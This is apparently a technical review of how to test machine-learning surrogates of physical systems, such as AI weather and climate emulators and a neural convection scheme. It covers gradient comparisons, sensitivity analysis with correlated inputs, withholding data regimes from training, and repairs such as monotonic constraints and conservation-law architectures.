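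The tests differ a lot in what they can detect. The comparison with larger changes checks the network only against itself, and the networks with the wrong gradients also passed it in the convection experiment. Agreement between events would not reveal a spurious dependence that the network relies on every time. Only the comparison with known mechanisms uses outside knowledge, and it depends on experts judging whether a pattern is plausible after they have seen it. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the result as consistency with established dynamics, not as validation.

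### Weather models and cyclone Xynthia

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjoint analysis of Cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010, as a reference for the gradients of a neural weather model. Doyle and colleagues published the adjoint analysis in 2014. The neural model, SFNO, predicts 73 variables six hours ahead on a global 0.25° grid. Baño-Medina and colleagues ran it for six steps and backpropagated to the starting state from J, the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours after the start.

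The two gradients had very similar shapes. In both, sensitivity to moisture was greatest in a narrow filament within an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that ran from west of the Azores towards Portugal. Sensitivity to the north–south wind also had the same S-shaped pattern. The researchers added a disturbance shaped like SFNO's gradient to the starting state, changing winds by at most about 1 m/s and temperatures by at most about 1 K. This strengthened the storm, and subtracting the disturbance weakened it by almost as much.

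Two features of SFNO's gradient looked wrong. The predicted wind depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, for which the researchers knew of no physical reason. It also depended very heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of each pressure surface. A physical simulator calculates geopotential from other variables, but SFNO receives it as a separate input, even though geopotential contains much of the same information as temperature and wind. The network appears to have assigned geopotential some of the effect of temperature and wind. That may be why disturbances that added moisture changed the storm's central pressure less in SFNO than in the physical model.

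The evidence is qualitative. The adjoint and SFNO started from different weather data and used different variables and resolutions, so the researchers compared the maps by eye and did not calculate an error like Chen's. They studied only one storm in detail, although they found the same dependence on geopotential in two typhoons. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, but the researchers reasonably argue that it could hardly have shaped the network because it made up only 0.01% of the samples. They examined what the network had learned and did not test whether it could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, a task at which a model failed in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025).

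Baño-Medina and colleagues also argue that gradients from neural networks escape the linear assumption that limits adjoints to a few days. This is true only in a narrow sense, because backpropagation and adjoints both follow a full nonlinear forecast and give a linear estimate around it. A network's estimate could hold for longer because small errors grow too slowly in the network. Penny, in slides for a workshop at the European weather centre ECMWF, argues that networks trained to minimise average error learn to suppress the growing disturbances that make weather chaotic. If so, a gradient that stays well behaved at long lead times may be a sign of a fault in the network.

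### A disturbance that stayed where it was

Weather services use gradients every day. To start a forecast, they have to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from incomplete observations. Many use 4D-Var, which searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits the observations over the following hours, guided by gradients from an adjoint model. A neural model with good gradients could do this work with a fraction of the computation.

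Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, compared the gradients of GraphCast and NeuralGCM with those of MPAS-A, a physical model with its own adjoint. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is purely neural. NeuralGCM, also from Google, combines a conventional solver for the large-scale winds with learned physics for small-scale processes. Before the comparison, the researchers checked that they had differentiated GraphCast correctly. The forward and backward calculations must give the same value for a certain product, and they agreed to 15 digits. Any oddity in the gradients therefore came from the network and not from an error in differentiating it.

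One experiment changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In both GraphCast and MPAS-A, a wave spread downstream, though its reach and strength differed. GraphCast also kept a strong response at the exact point of the change, but MPAS-A did not. A jet of 50 m/s carries air about 1,100 km in six hours, so the disturbance should have moved on.

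The backward calculation had the same fault. With J as the temperature at that point, MPAS-A's gradient showed sensitivity to temperatures upstream. GraphCast's showed sensitivity only at the point itself, like the two-cell surrogate that ignores cell A. One plausible cause is that GraphCast adds a learned change to the current state, so any disturbance stays in place unless the network has learned to remove it. Its training data contain smooth weather and no isolated one-point disturbances, so training would have done little to teach the network this.

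GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A, with strong signals above the jet. This is weaker evidence, because MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out clouds and convection, which makes it a poor reference for moisture. NeuralGCM did better. Its gradients showed sensible upstream patterns, which the researchers attribute to its conventional solver, but the gradients were still noisy at several heights, probably because of the learned physics.

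Tian and colleagues warn that a 4D-Var system using GraphCast's adjoint could fit a single observation by making noisy changes far from it, spoiling the forecast elsewhere. Their comparison covers one date, one location and six hours, and like the Xynthia study it relies mostly on maps. The title of their 2026 journal version refers to "fundamental limitations" in these gradients.

The Xynthia result is more favourable, but the two studies examined different quantities. The kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay is an average over about 500 grid points, which smooths out noise that would show at a single point. The studies also used different networks and lead times, so neither result settles how good the gradients of weather models are in general.

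### The convection scheme that crashed

A faulty gradient had already stopped a climate model several years earlier. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to represent individual storm clouds, so they need a separate formula, called a parameterization, for the heat and moisture that clouds move up and down. Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton replaced this formula with a neural network that predicted the rates of heating and moistening at each height in a column of air, mainly from the temperature and humidity at those heights.

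*Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on 80 days of a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered tropical belt. The simulation had a grid spacing of 4 km, and its output was averaged into boxes 160 km wide. Networks of this kind could simulate a single column of the atmosphere accurately, but when one was coupled to a model of the moving atmosphere in 2019, the simulation crashed after six days.

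To find the cause, they calculated the network's linear response function, a table of gradients with a row for each output and a column for each input. The simulation had 34 levels and the network used two variables at each, so the table was 68 by 68. For example, one entry is the rate at which heating at 5 km changes with humidity at 12 km.

The table led Brenowitz and Bretherton to the inputs from the upper atmosphere. Deep clouds lift moisture to great heights, so moist air aloft accompanies heavy rain in the training data. The network had apparently treated the moisture as a cause of the rain, although it is mostly a result. This did no harm while the detailed simulation supplied the inputs. In the coupled model, the network's heating changes the air that forms its next input, so errors from a wrong link can build up. They retrained the network without upper-level temperature and humidity,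 and the coupled simulation became stable.

### Coupling the gradients to a wave

A table of gradients describes one column of air and cannot by itself show whether the columns will be stable together. The 2020 study therefore combined it with a simple model of gravity waves, the oscillations that occur when rising air becomes heavier than its surroundings, sinks back and overshoots. For small disturbances, three equations describe the wave:

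change in humidity = −(vertical wind × background humidity gradient) + moistening by the network

change in heat content = −(vertical wind × background heat gradient) + heating by the network

change in vertical wind = push from buoyancy − drag

Replacing the network with the table of gradients in the first two equations makes the whole system linear. Each possible wave grows or shrinks in proportion to exp(λ·t), where the real part of λ is the growth rate and the imaginary part gives the speed. A computer can find every wave of a given length almost instantly.

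With all inputs included, the system had many growing waves. One, with a wavelength of about 6,300 km, travelled at 44 m/s and had a growth rate of 1.29 a day. At that rate a disturbance grows more than 2,000-fold in six days. Brenowitz and colleagues then set the columns for the upper levels to zero, separately and together, and recorded the fastest growing wave each time:

| Upper-level inputs removed | Highest speed of a growing wave (m/s) | Coupled simulation |
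|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | crashed |
| temperature | 50 | – |
| humidity | 100 | – |
| both | 1 | stable |

Waves that grew in place did not cause crashes, so the speed at which waves travel matters. Removing only one of the two variables left growing waves that travelled fast, and removing humidity alone made them travel faster.

Most of the evidence in the other cases is a mismatch between a curve or map and what an expert expects, and the expert may be wrong. Here the gradients identified particular inputs, and removing them fixed an obvious failure. The network had also passed a less demanding test. When the researchers varied the moisture and stability of the lower atmosphere, two well-known controls on storms, it predicted more rain in moist, unstable air, as observations show. Varying only the inputs that experts consider most important would therefore not have revealed the fault.

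The same fix failed for another network, which had been trained on a different climate model. Its simulations crashed within 2 to 15 days, and after the researchers removed the upper half of its inputs it still crashed after about three days. The wave calculation, however, found many fast-growing waves that moved at 5 to 20 m/s, and predicted that they would nearly vanish if the network's output were averaged over many randomly altered copies of the input. Simulations with the coupled model were consistent with this prediction. None lasted more than 21 days with random alterations of 15% or less, but some did with 20%. Brenowitz and colleagues do not recommend this averaging as a general remedy, because such large alterations push the network outside its training data.

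Learned schemes have since moved closer to routine use. NeuralGCM's developers train the learned physics together with the solver, so training takes into account how the network's output affects the simulation. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) reports coupling a learned scheme for the drag of small gravity waves to the global model of China's national weather service. The developers built the scheme's tangent-linear and adjoint versions at the same time, for use in 4D-Var. 4D-Var uses these gradients to estimate the starting state, so an error in them would directly affect that estimate.

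### Warming the sea without the carbon dioxide

Other groups have replaced the whole atmosphere model. The Allen Institute for AI, where Bretherton now works, develops the climate emulator ACE, which predicts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. Its main external inputs are sunlight, sea ice, sea-surface temperature and, in later versions, carbon dioxide (CO2) concentration. ACE can simulate centuries without crashing, so the question now is whether it responds correctly when those inputs change.

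One test warms one patch of ocean at a time and records how much radiation leaves the planet. The location matters because warming in some places changes clouds far away. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, compared ACE2 with a physical atmosphere model on this test. The global radiation responses were similar overall but differed in spatial detail, and both models could reconstruct the historical changes in radiation from the pattern of sea temperatures. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) applied three versions of ACE to the same question. Two had been trained on sea temperatures that repeat every year, so they had to extrapolate for any unusually warm patch.

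In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious fault in an earlier version, ACE2-SHiELD, which emulates the US physical model SHiELD. ACE2-SHiELD reproduced the climate of recent decades accurately. But when researchers raised all sea temperatures by 4 K and left CO2 at its historical level, it predicted only slight warming over the oceans and cooling over land, whereas land warms in SHiELD.

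The training simulations covered 1940 to 2020, when sea temperature and CO2 rose together. In the emulator, much of the warming that the sea causes in SHiELD came from CO2 instead. With CO2 held at its 1979 level and the sea warming as observed, the emulator predicted that air temperature would rise by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. The cooling over land resembles the learned model 3·x1 − x2, in which the effect of one input is too large and the effect of the other has the wrong sign.

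ACE2-SOM, a version with a simple interactive ocean, also responded too strongly to CO2 relative to the sea. Its training data covered climates with one, two and four times the recent CO2, in which the ocean had already adjusted. When CO2 suddenly quadrupled, the emulated stratosphere reached its final temperature in less than 15 days, against about 60 in SHiELD. The lower atmosphere jumped towards a fully warmed climate within about 90 days, although the ocean had hardly changed. Rainfall at first dropped by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times as much as in SHiELD.

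Clark and colleagues broke the correlation with new SHiELD training simulations. In nine five-year runs, the sea warmed steadily by 1 K a year while the CO2 concentration jumped every 30 days to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level. They trained a new emulator on 90 simulated years from a mixture of these runs and the older kinds, whereas the earlier versions had used about 132 and 120 years. In the 4 K test, the new emulator's warming pattern differed from SHiELD's by a root-mean-square error of only 0.22 K. The emulator also reproduced the response to a sudden quadrupling of CO2.

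To check that the new runs were responsible, they trained otherwise identical emulators on 90 years of data that excluded those runs, using two random seeds for each design. These emulators did better than the earlier versions but still failed the 4 K test and responded too quickly to the jump in CO2. Yet they had predicted near-surface temperature reasonably well with CO2 fixed at its 1979 level. That test departed too little from the historical combination of inputs to expose the fault, so an engineer who ran only that test would have accepted a faulty emulator.

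In 1,000-year runs, the new emulator stayed stable in three of four climates. In the fourth, the stratosphere changed abruptly in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. Clark and colleagues have not found the cause. They also compare the emulator only with SHiELD, whose errors it inherits.

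## When does the check itself mislead?

A check can pass a faulty surrogate or fail a sound one. The climate emulator, for example, handled a small departure from the historical record but failed on a larger one, so the smaller test alone would have missed the fault. Either mistake can happen when the tester chooses the wrong input combinations, misjudges what the correct response should be, or decides what to expect only after seeing the surrogate's response curve.

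### Combinations that never occur

Sweeping one correlated input while holding the other fixed soon takes the surrogate outside its training data. In the two-input example, x2 typically lies within 0.05 of x1. Moving x2 from 1 to −1 while x1 stays at 1 puts them 2 apart, 40 times that distance. Permutation importance has the same problem. It measures how much accuracy falls after one input's values are shuffled among the records, and the shuffling pairs values that never occur together. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the resulting scores can be highly misleading when inputs depend on one another.

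An error at such a point matters only if the point is physically possible. The 2 mm tube heated over 6 m cannot exist at the stated outlet quality, so no prediction for it is right or wrong. Other combinations are possible but missing from the data, and a designer may well ask for a prediction at one of them. Checking that prediction requires a new simulator run or laboratory test.

Conditional sampling avoids the problem by changing an input only to values that occur alongside the other inputs. The Sobol' indices are still defined for such samples, but their meaning changes. For example, the true law y = 2·x1 doesn't use x2, but x2 nearly determines x1, so fixing x2 removes nearly all the variance of y. The first-order index of x2 is the squared correlation, ρ² = 1/1.0025, or about 0.9975. The total index of x1 falls to 1 − ρ², because x1 hardly varies once x2 is fixed. Iooss and Prieur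 (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive formulas of this kind for linear models with normally distributed inputs.

| Index, with correlated inputs | True law, 2·x1 | Learned model, 3·x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, x1 | 1 | 0.9994 |
| First-order, x2 | 0.9975 | 0.9944 |
| Total, x1 | 0.0025 | 0.0056 |
| Total, x2 | 0 | 0.0006 |

An analyst who drops inputs with tiny total indices would drop x1, the only real cause. The indices in the table are also nearly the same for the faulty model and the true law, whereas with independent inputs they were 0.9 and 0.1 for the faulty model and 1 and 0 for the true law. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that indices for dependent inputs are no longer shares of variance. If an input's first-order index is well above its total index, that is a useful warning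 of dependence, since it cannot happen when the inputs are independent.

Conditional shuffling can mislead in the same way. Ordinary shuffling of x2 raises the learned model's mean squared error from 0.0025 to about 2, which is half the variance of y. Shuffling x2 only among records with the same x1 leaves the error at 0.0025, and the corresponding shuffle of x1 raises it to only 0.03. Both inputs then look almost irrelevant, because each can substitute for the other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that conditional shuffling changes what the score means.

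Researchers disagree about whether extrapolation or understated importance is the worse fault. Zhu and Apley (2025) report in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that Hooker and colleagues recommend conditional shuffling because it avoids extrapolation. Zhu and Apley consider the understated importance that results just as serious. Conditional scores suit an engineer who uses the surrogate to forecast, but are of little help to a designer who plans to change one input alone.

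### Small steps and grouped inputs

Accumulated local effects, which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced, follow a route between the two. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the range of the input into narrow intervals.
2. For each record in an interval, predict the output with the input at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, leaving the record's other inputs alone.
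3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

For the learned model, the curves have slopes of 3 for x1 and −1 for x2, which reveals both errors, and no step goes far from a real record. Averaging the predictions of all records with a given x2 would be much worse, because even for the true law that curve rises with a slope of 1.995, although x2 has no effect.

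The method needs intervals about as narrow as the spread of one input around the other, which leaves few records in each. With 1,000 records and intervals 0.05 wide, an interval at the centre of the range of x1 holds about 20 records, and one two standard deviations out holds about three. Different records also supply different parts of the curve, so the whole curve may not describe any single system. Averaging can still cancel opposite effects.

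Zhu and Apley address the cancelling with a score that accumulates each local effect along its own path and then takes the variance of the paths. For a linear model with inputs of variance 1, the score is the squared coefficient: about 9 and 1 for the learned model, and 4 and 0 for the true law. Unlike variance shares, these scores don't add up to the variance of the output, and Zhu and Apley argue that they should not. If two inputs have equal positive effects but a strong negative correlation, the output barely varies. Scores that had to add up to its variance would both be close to zero, even though changing either input alone would change the output. In their comparisons, the new scores ranked inputs much as ordinary shuffling did when the model extrapolated well, and more reliably when it did not.

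Grouping correlated inputs avoids having to divide the output variance between them. An analyst can treat x1 and x2 as one input, which varies independently of all the others, and calculate one index for the pair. This index can again be interpreted as a share of the variance. But it equals 1 for the true law, for 3·x1 − x2 and for 2·x2, so grouping cannot detect a spurious dependence within the group.

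Shapley effects give each correlated input its own score, but for the true law the scores are 0.501 for x1 and 0.499 for x2, so the unused input scores about as high as the one the law uses. They also cannot separate the effect of correlation from that of interaction.

### How much of the input space a sweep covers

The figure of 0.25% for sweeps with ten inputs comes from Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. The ball that contains every sweep from the centre fills this fraction of a cube with d dimensions:

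fraction = π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ball fills 52% of the cube for three inputs and 16% for five. The corners of the cube, where several inputs are extreme together, lie outside the ball. In the beam example, the corners include a long, shallow beam under a heavy load, a case a designer would particularly want to get right.

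The percentage overstates the danger for some models. If the inputs don't interact, sweeps from one baseline describe the surrogate completely. A few extra predictions can test this by comparing the change in output when all inputs are raised together with the sum of the changes when each is raised alone. For y = x1·x2, raising either input alone from 0 to 1 leaves y at 0, but raising both increases it by 1, so one baseline is not enough. Agreement at one corner of the input space does not rule out interactions at the others.

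Sweeping from many baselines spread over the input space is a better remedy, but the results no longer fit in a single plot. Random baselines also bring back the impossible combinations if the inputs are correlated. Baselines taken from real records avoid these combinations, but they miss any corners of the space that nobody has tested.

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, drawn from the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. They concluded that 42% failed to explore the input space properly. Of the 280, 34% had changed one input at a time, 41% had used a global method, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear.

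Practice differed considerably between fields. According to the review's 2017 preprint, 38 of 65 engineering papers used global methods and 16 used single sweeps, compared with 11 and 13 of 43 papers in Earth science. These papers cover models of every kind, so the figures are only a rough guide to practice with machine-learning surrogates. Highly cited papers may also follow better practice than most.

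Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers keep to sweeps of one input at a time partly because these are easy to interpret and partly because changing many inputs together makes a simulator more likely to crash. They see the crashes as an advantage of global methods, because crashes expose errors. A surrogate seldom exposes errors this way, since it returns a number even for an impossible input.

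Their criticism concerns sweeps that analysts use to rank uncertain inputs. It applies less to a sweep that finds the wrong sign or shape in a response, because one wrong response at a possible baseline is enough to establish a fault. If the sweep finds no fault, that result covers only the baselines tested.

### When the expectation is wrong

Engineers may know a rule well and still misjudge where it applies. Adding insulation normally reduces heat loss, so a tester might require a surrogate for pipe insulation to predict less loss as the thickness grows. But insulation also enlarges the surface that gives off heat to the air. For a pipe of outer radius r₀ with insulation out to radius r, the heat loss per metre is

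Q = 2π·ΔT / [ln(r/r₀)/k + 1/(h·r)]

where ΔT is the temperature difference between pipe and air, k is the conductivity of the insulation and h measures how easily heat passes from the surface to the air. If h stays constant, the loss is greatest at r = k/h. With k = 0.05 W/(m·K) and h = 5 W/(m²·K), this radius is 10 mm.

A pipe with a radius of 30 mm is already past the radius at which heat loss peaks, so every layer of insulation reduces the loss. But insulating a tube with a radius of 3 mm out to 10 mm increases the loss by about 51%, and the loss doesn't return to that of the bare tube until the insulation reaches about 73 mm. A tester who expected insulation to always reduce heat loss would fail a correct surrogate for thin tubes and pass one that had learned that rule from large pipes.

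Some relations weaken instead of changing sign. In the tropics, wind speeds rise markedly as the pressure at sea level falls below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes, *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* shows a much looser link, and light winds often accompany low pressure. A test that required strong winds wherever pressure was low would therefore reject accurate forecasts outside the tropics. Similarly, a test that required river flow to fall with warming would reject accurate predictions for glacier-fed rivers.

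Reference data and simulators can mislead in the same way. ERA5, the standard reference for weather surrogates, is a global weather record that combines observations with a physical model, and it underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that a model can match ERA5 without having realistic winds, and that winds stronger than ERA5's are not necessarily too strong. They therefore also used observed storm tracks and the starting states of Europe's operational forecasts as references.

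Reichert and colleagues describe the expected responses in their tests as "assumed to be known, at least qualitatively", which is a sensible way to treat any expectation. Palar and colleagues note that an engineer's intuition is limited by their knowledge and experience. A tester can reduce the risk by asking a second expert to look for exceptions to each rule. Conservation laws and exact symmetries are safer than rules of thumb, but they cover fewer responses. If several different kinds of model agree with each other but contradict the expectation, which is one of the outcomes Reichert and colleagues distinguish, the expectation itself needs checking.

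### The cyclones that a weather model never saw

A surrogate can respond correctly wherever anyone checks it and still fail in conditions outside its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, NVIDIA's neural weather model, could forecast strong tropical cyclones when its training data included only weak ones.

They trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, in five versions of the training set:

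- the full data
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- the data with the same number of other moments removed at random, as a control
- the data without the strong cyclones of the western Pacific
- the data without the strong cyclones of the North Atlantic

They trained five copies on each set and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

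The models trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, but they could not forecast how strong those cyclones would be. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose central pressure fell to 960 hPa in ERA5, their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa. The control models forecast these storms about as well as the models trained on the full data, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure.

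A few forecasts for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. A tester who counted only threshold crossings would have scored these as successes.

The models trained without one ocean's strong cyclones did better there, presumably because they could learn from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, they nearly matched the models trained on everything. Training on strong storms outside the tropics helped much less, although their central pressures are just as low. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour.

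The Xynthia study had a more favourable result for a related model, which *sensitivity fields* (2025) identifies as FourCastNetv2: the model's gradients broadly resembled those of a physical model. The two results are compatible because the Xynthia gradients describe small changes around a storm within the range of the training data, while the cyclone experiment tests models on storms outside that range. Calculating gradients for the retrained FourCastNet models would show whether the same network can produce a plausible gradient map and still fail on such storms.

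### Would a physical law have caught it?

Well above the surface, the winds of a mature cyclone nearly satisfy the gradient-wind balance, in which the inward push of pressure matches the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g·(dZ/dr) = V²/r + f·V

Z is the height of a constant-pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation at the given latitude. For a 50 m/s wind 50 km from the centre at 20° north, the right-hand side is about 0.0525 m/s², so the pressure surface should rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre away from the centre.

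Sun and Hassanzadeh's group found that ERA5's Category 5 storms satisfied this balance, but the FourCastNet forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre. Models trained on the full data violated it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, so the check revealed a real fault in both sets of models but did not show which would fail to forecast strong storms. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports similar deviations in other AI models, even though many of the simulated wind fields looked convincing.

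Newer models forecast cyclones much better. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, the strongest model, Google DeepMind's FGN, gave the observed storm positions a higher probability than Europe's physics-based ensemble did. FGN and another model, GenCast, also reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in the operational data, once the researchers adjusted for differences in the overall range of each. Both models still tended to underestimate peak winds.

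These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't show how they would perform on unseen storms. Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence of how well a model predicts a cyclone's strength, since the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not unusual.

Withholding a whole regime from training is therefore a stricter test than checking responses within the data, and engineers can use it for other surrogates. The computing time depends on the model. Each FourCastNet copy took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so all 25 took roughly 700 processor-days, whereas retraining a small surrogate on a few hundred laboratory tests may take minutes. The result applies to the training procedure rather than the final model, because the engineer will usually retrain with the withheld cases included before using the surrogate.

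Even in a new regime, a model can respond correctly for the wrong reason. Zhu and Apley recall that sailors who ate citrus fruit avoided scurvy, but boiled citrus juice did not protect them because boiling degrades vitamin C. A model with citrus as its only input would show scurvy falling as citrus intake rises, as expected, but would fail for boiled juice. No sweep of that input could expose the fault, because the model has no input for vitamin C. The tester needs an experiment that varies the measured input and the suspected cause separately.

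### Explanations found afterwards

Writing expectations down before plotting guards against hindsight. If a surrogate for a 30 mm pipe shows heat loss rising with insulation, an engineer who had written nothing down might remember that insulation can increase heat loss and accept the curve. An engineer who had already calculated the critical radius, k/h, as 10 mm would know that this happens only in pipes with a smaller radius than that.

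Statisticians call this problem HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Saltelli and colleagues discuss it in their 2017 preprint alongside confirmation bias, the tendency to look for the effect one expects. Both affect how people read response curves.

Checking the signs of a surrogate's responses gives weaker evidence when the tester explains them in hindsight. Suppose a surrogate with ten inputs has learned nothing, so its response to each input is equally likely to rise or fall. It will match ten signs written down in advance about once in 1,000 cases. If the tester would accept an explanation for either direction on six of the inputs, only the other four signs count, and the same surrogate passes once in 16 cases.

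Analysts can also change the result through their choice of input ranges. For 3·x1 − x2 with independent inputs of equal spread, halving the spread of x2 lowers its sensitivity index from 0.1 to 0.027, small enough for many analysts to ignore, although the model has not changed. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust input uncertainties until the output looks acceptable.

The remedy is to record the expected responses, the baselines, the ranges and the size of deviation that counts as a failure before running anything. Engineers can test their own judgement by asking a colleague to mix the surrogate's curves with upside-down copies. If they find convincing reasons for the upside-down curves too, their approval of the originals is weak evidence that the originals are right.

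Writing expectations down first may lead an engineer to dismiss real behaviour that the surrogate reveals but nobody predicted. An unexpected curve can still lead to a discovery if the engineer treats the later explanation as a new hypothesis. For the insulated tube, the explanation predicts that heat loss peaks at a radius of k/h, and a few measurements at different insulation thicknesses, or with a different insulating material, would test this.

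## What can be done when a surrogate fails?

An engineer whose surrogate fails a check can restrict its use, change its inputs or training data, or build known physics into the model. Each repair removes some wrong responses, but some repairs also reduce accuracy. Few studies measure both effects, and many report only the held-out error, which may not have revealed the fault.

### Restricting the range of use

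The easiest repair is to keep the surrogate but use it only where its responses were right. Separate limits on each input are easy to write down, but they can still allow combinations of inputs where the surrogate fails. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, kept only the tube tests within the valid ranges of two standard heat-flux formulas, Biasi and Bowring. Both formulas had an average error of about 7% on those tests, but nearly one test in five was off by more than 10%, and the worst errors were 172% and 626%. A surrogate restricted in the same way could have similar failures within its limits.

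Restriction also leaves a spurious dependence in place, so it is of little help to a designer who wants to change one input alone.

### Dropping and recombining inputs

Removing an input from a surrogate stops it from depending on that input. Brenowitz and Bretherton stabilised their convection scheme by removing the upper-level inputs. But the engineer has to know which input to remove. In the two-input example, dropping x2 leaves the true law, while dropping x1 leaves the wrong law, 2·x2, which still has an R² of 0.9975.

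Dropping an input also discards any real information it carried. Furlong and colleagues left out heated length and inlet conditions for their study of eight rod-bundle tests, and the plain network's average error on held-out tubes was 11.6%. The earlier model with inlet conditions had an error of 2.9%, although on a different test set.

Combining inputs can remove a false dependence with less effort. A surrogate for the drag on a sphere that receives only the Reynolds number cannot use diameter as a proxy for viscosity. Adding mass per unit area and bending stiffness as inputs helped the sound-transmission forests in a similar way, although they also kept the original inputs.

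### Adding data that break the correlation

A few well-chosen cases can improve a surrogate more than thousands of ordinary ones. In the two-input example, adding ten cases in which x1 and x2 vary independently to the 100 noisy ones cuts the standard error of x2's coefficient from 1 to about 0.11, nearly as much as 10,000 ordinary cases would. The simulations with randomly varied carbon dioxide helped the climate emulator in the same way.

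Someone still has to decide where the new cases should go. Nicodemus (2022), in *A methodology to assess and improve the physics consistency*, of a neural regression model, proposed a procedure for engineering data:

1. Approximate the trained network by a separate polynomial in each region of the input space, using a Taylor series. For one input near a point a, this is f(x) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)·(x − a) + ½·f″(a)·(x − a)².
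2. Compare each polynomial with the physics. For concrete, for example, a positive slope of strength against water content would normally be a fault.
3. In any region that fails, add data points and retrain the network.
4. If no more data can be had, retrain with an extra term in the training objective that penalises the wrong response.

The polynomials give numerical values for the slope and curvature in each region, whereas a sweep covers one line through the space. The method also searches for singular behaviour in the network's predictions.

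Nicodemus applied the last step to a network that predicts concrete strength, adding a penalty on the network's response to superplasticizer. That input needs care because superplasticizer strengthens concrete largely by letting engineers use less water, so its effect at a fixed water content is much less certain than the effect of water itself.

A computer can also search for a surrogate's faults. *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (2022) describes a search that found physical inconsistencies in two aircraft performance models and then made both more consistent with engineers' knowledge.

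### Monotonic constraints

If an output should only rise with an input, the training objective can include a penalty on every falling slope:

penalty = λ · Σ max(0, −∂ŷ/∂x)²

The sum runs over chosen points, which need no measured outputs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Boosted trees can enforce the rule exactly by rejecting any split that breaks it.

*Physics-informed regularisation procedure in neural networks* tested a physics-informed penalty for predicting the impulse that a nearby explosion delivers to a rigid target. The study compared a constrained network with an ordinary one while withholding various parts of the data. Four of the five statistically significant differences in performance favoured the constrained network. The constraint therefore seems to have supplied some of the information missing from the data.

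Constraining the sign of an effect does not constrain its size. Requiring a non-negative slope for x2 would rule out 3·x1 − x2 and push the fit to the true law, but it would accept the incorrect x1 + x2. A wrong constraint also causes errors. For example, a river-flow model forced to predict less flow under warming would be wrong for rivers fed by glaciers.

### Conservation laws in the architecture

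A network can be designed to obey a conservation law. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, use units that each hold a store of water. Every day, learned gates divide the store into a share for the river, a share lost to evaporation and a share that stays. The three shares always add up to 1, so no choice of weights can create or destroy water. For example, if a unit holds 100 mm, sends 5% to the river, loses 3% to evaporation and receives 10 mm of rain, it holds 92 + 10 = 102 mm the next day.

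The group then added processes to a single unit and tested the resulting versions on 15 US catchments. The best version was almost as accurate as an LSTM. Letting water drain downwards out of the soil greatly improved predictions in dry and snowy catchments but made them worse in rain-dominated ones, so the drainage assumption doesn't hold equally well everywhere.

Requiring a surrogate to obey a conservation law can lower its accuracy if the measurements don't balance. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that this might explain why LSTMs outperform process-based models. Rain gauges miss some rain, and water can enter or leave a catchment underground. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct for these imbalances, but a model that must account for all the recorded water has less freedom to do so.

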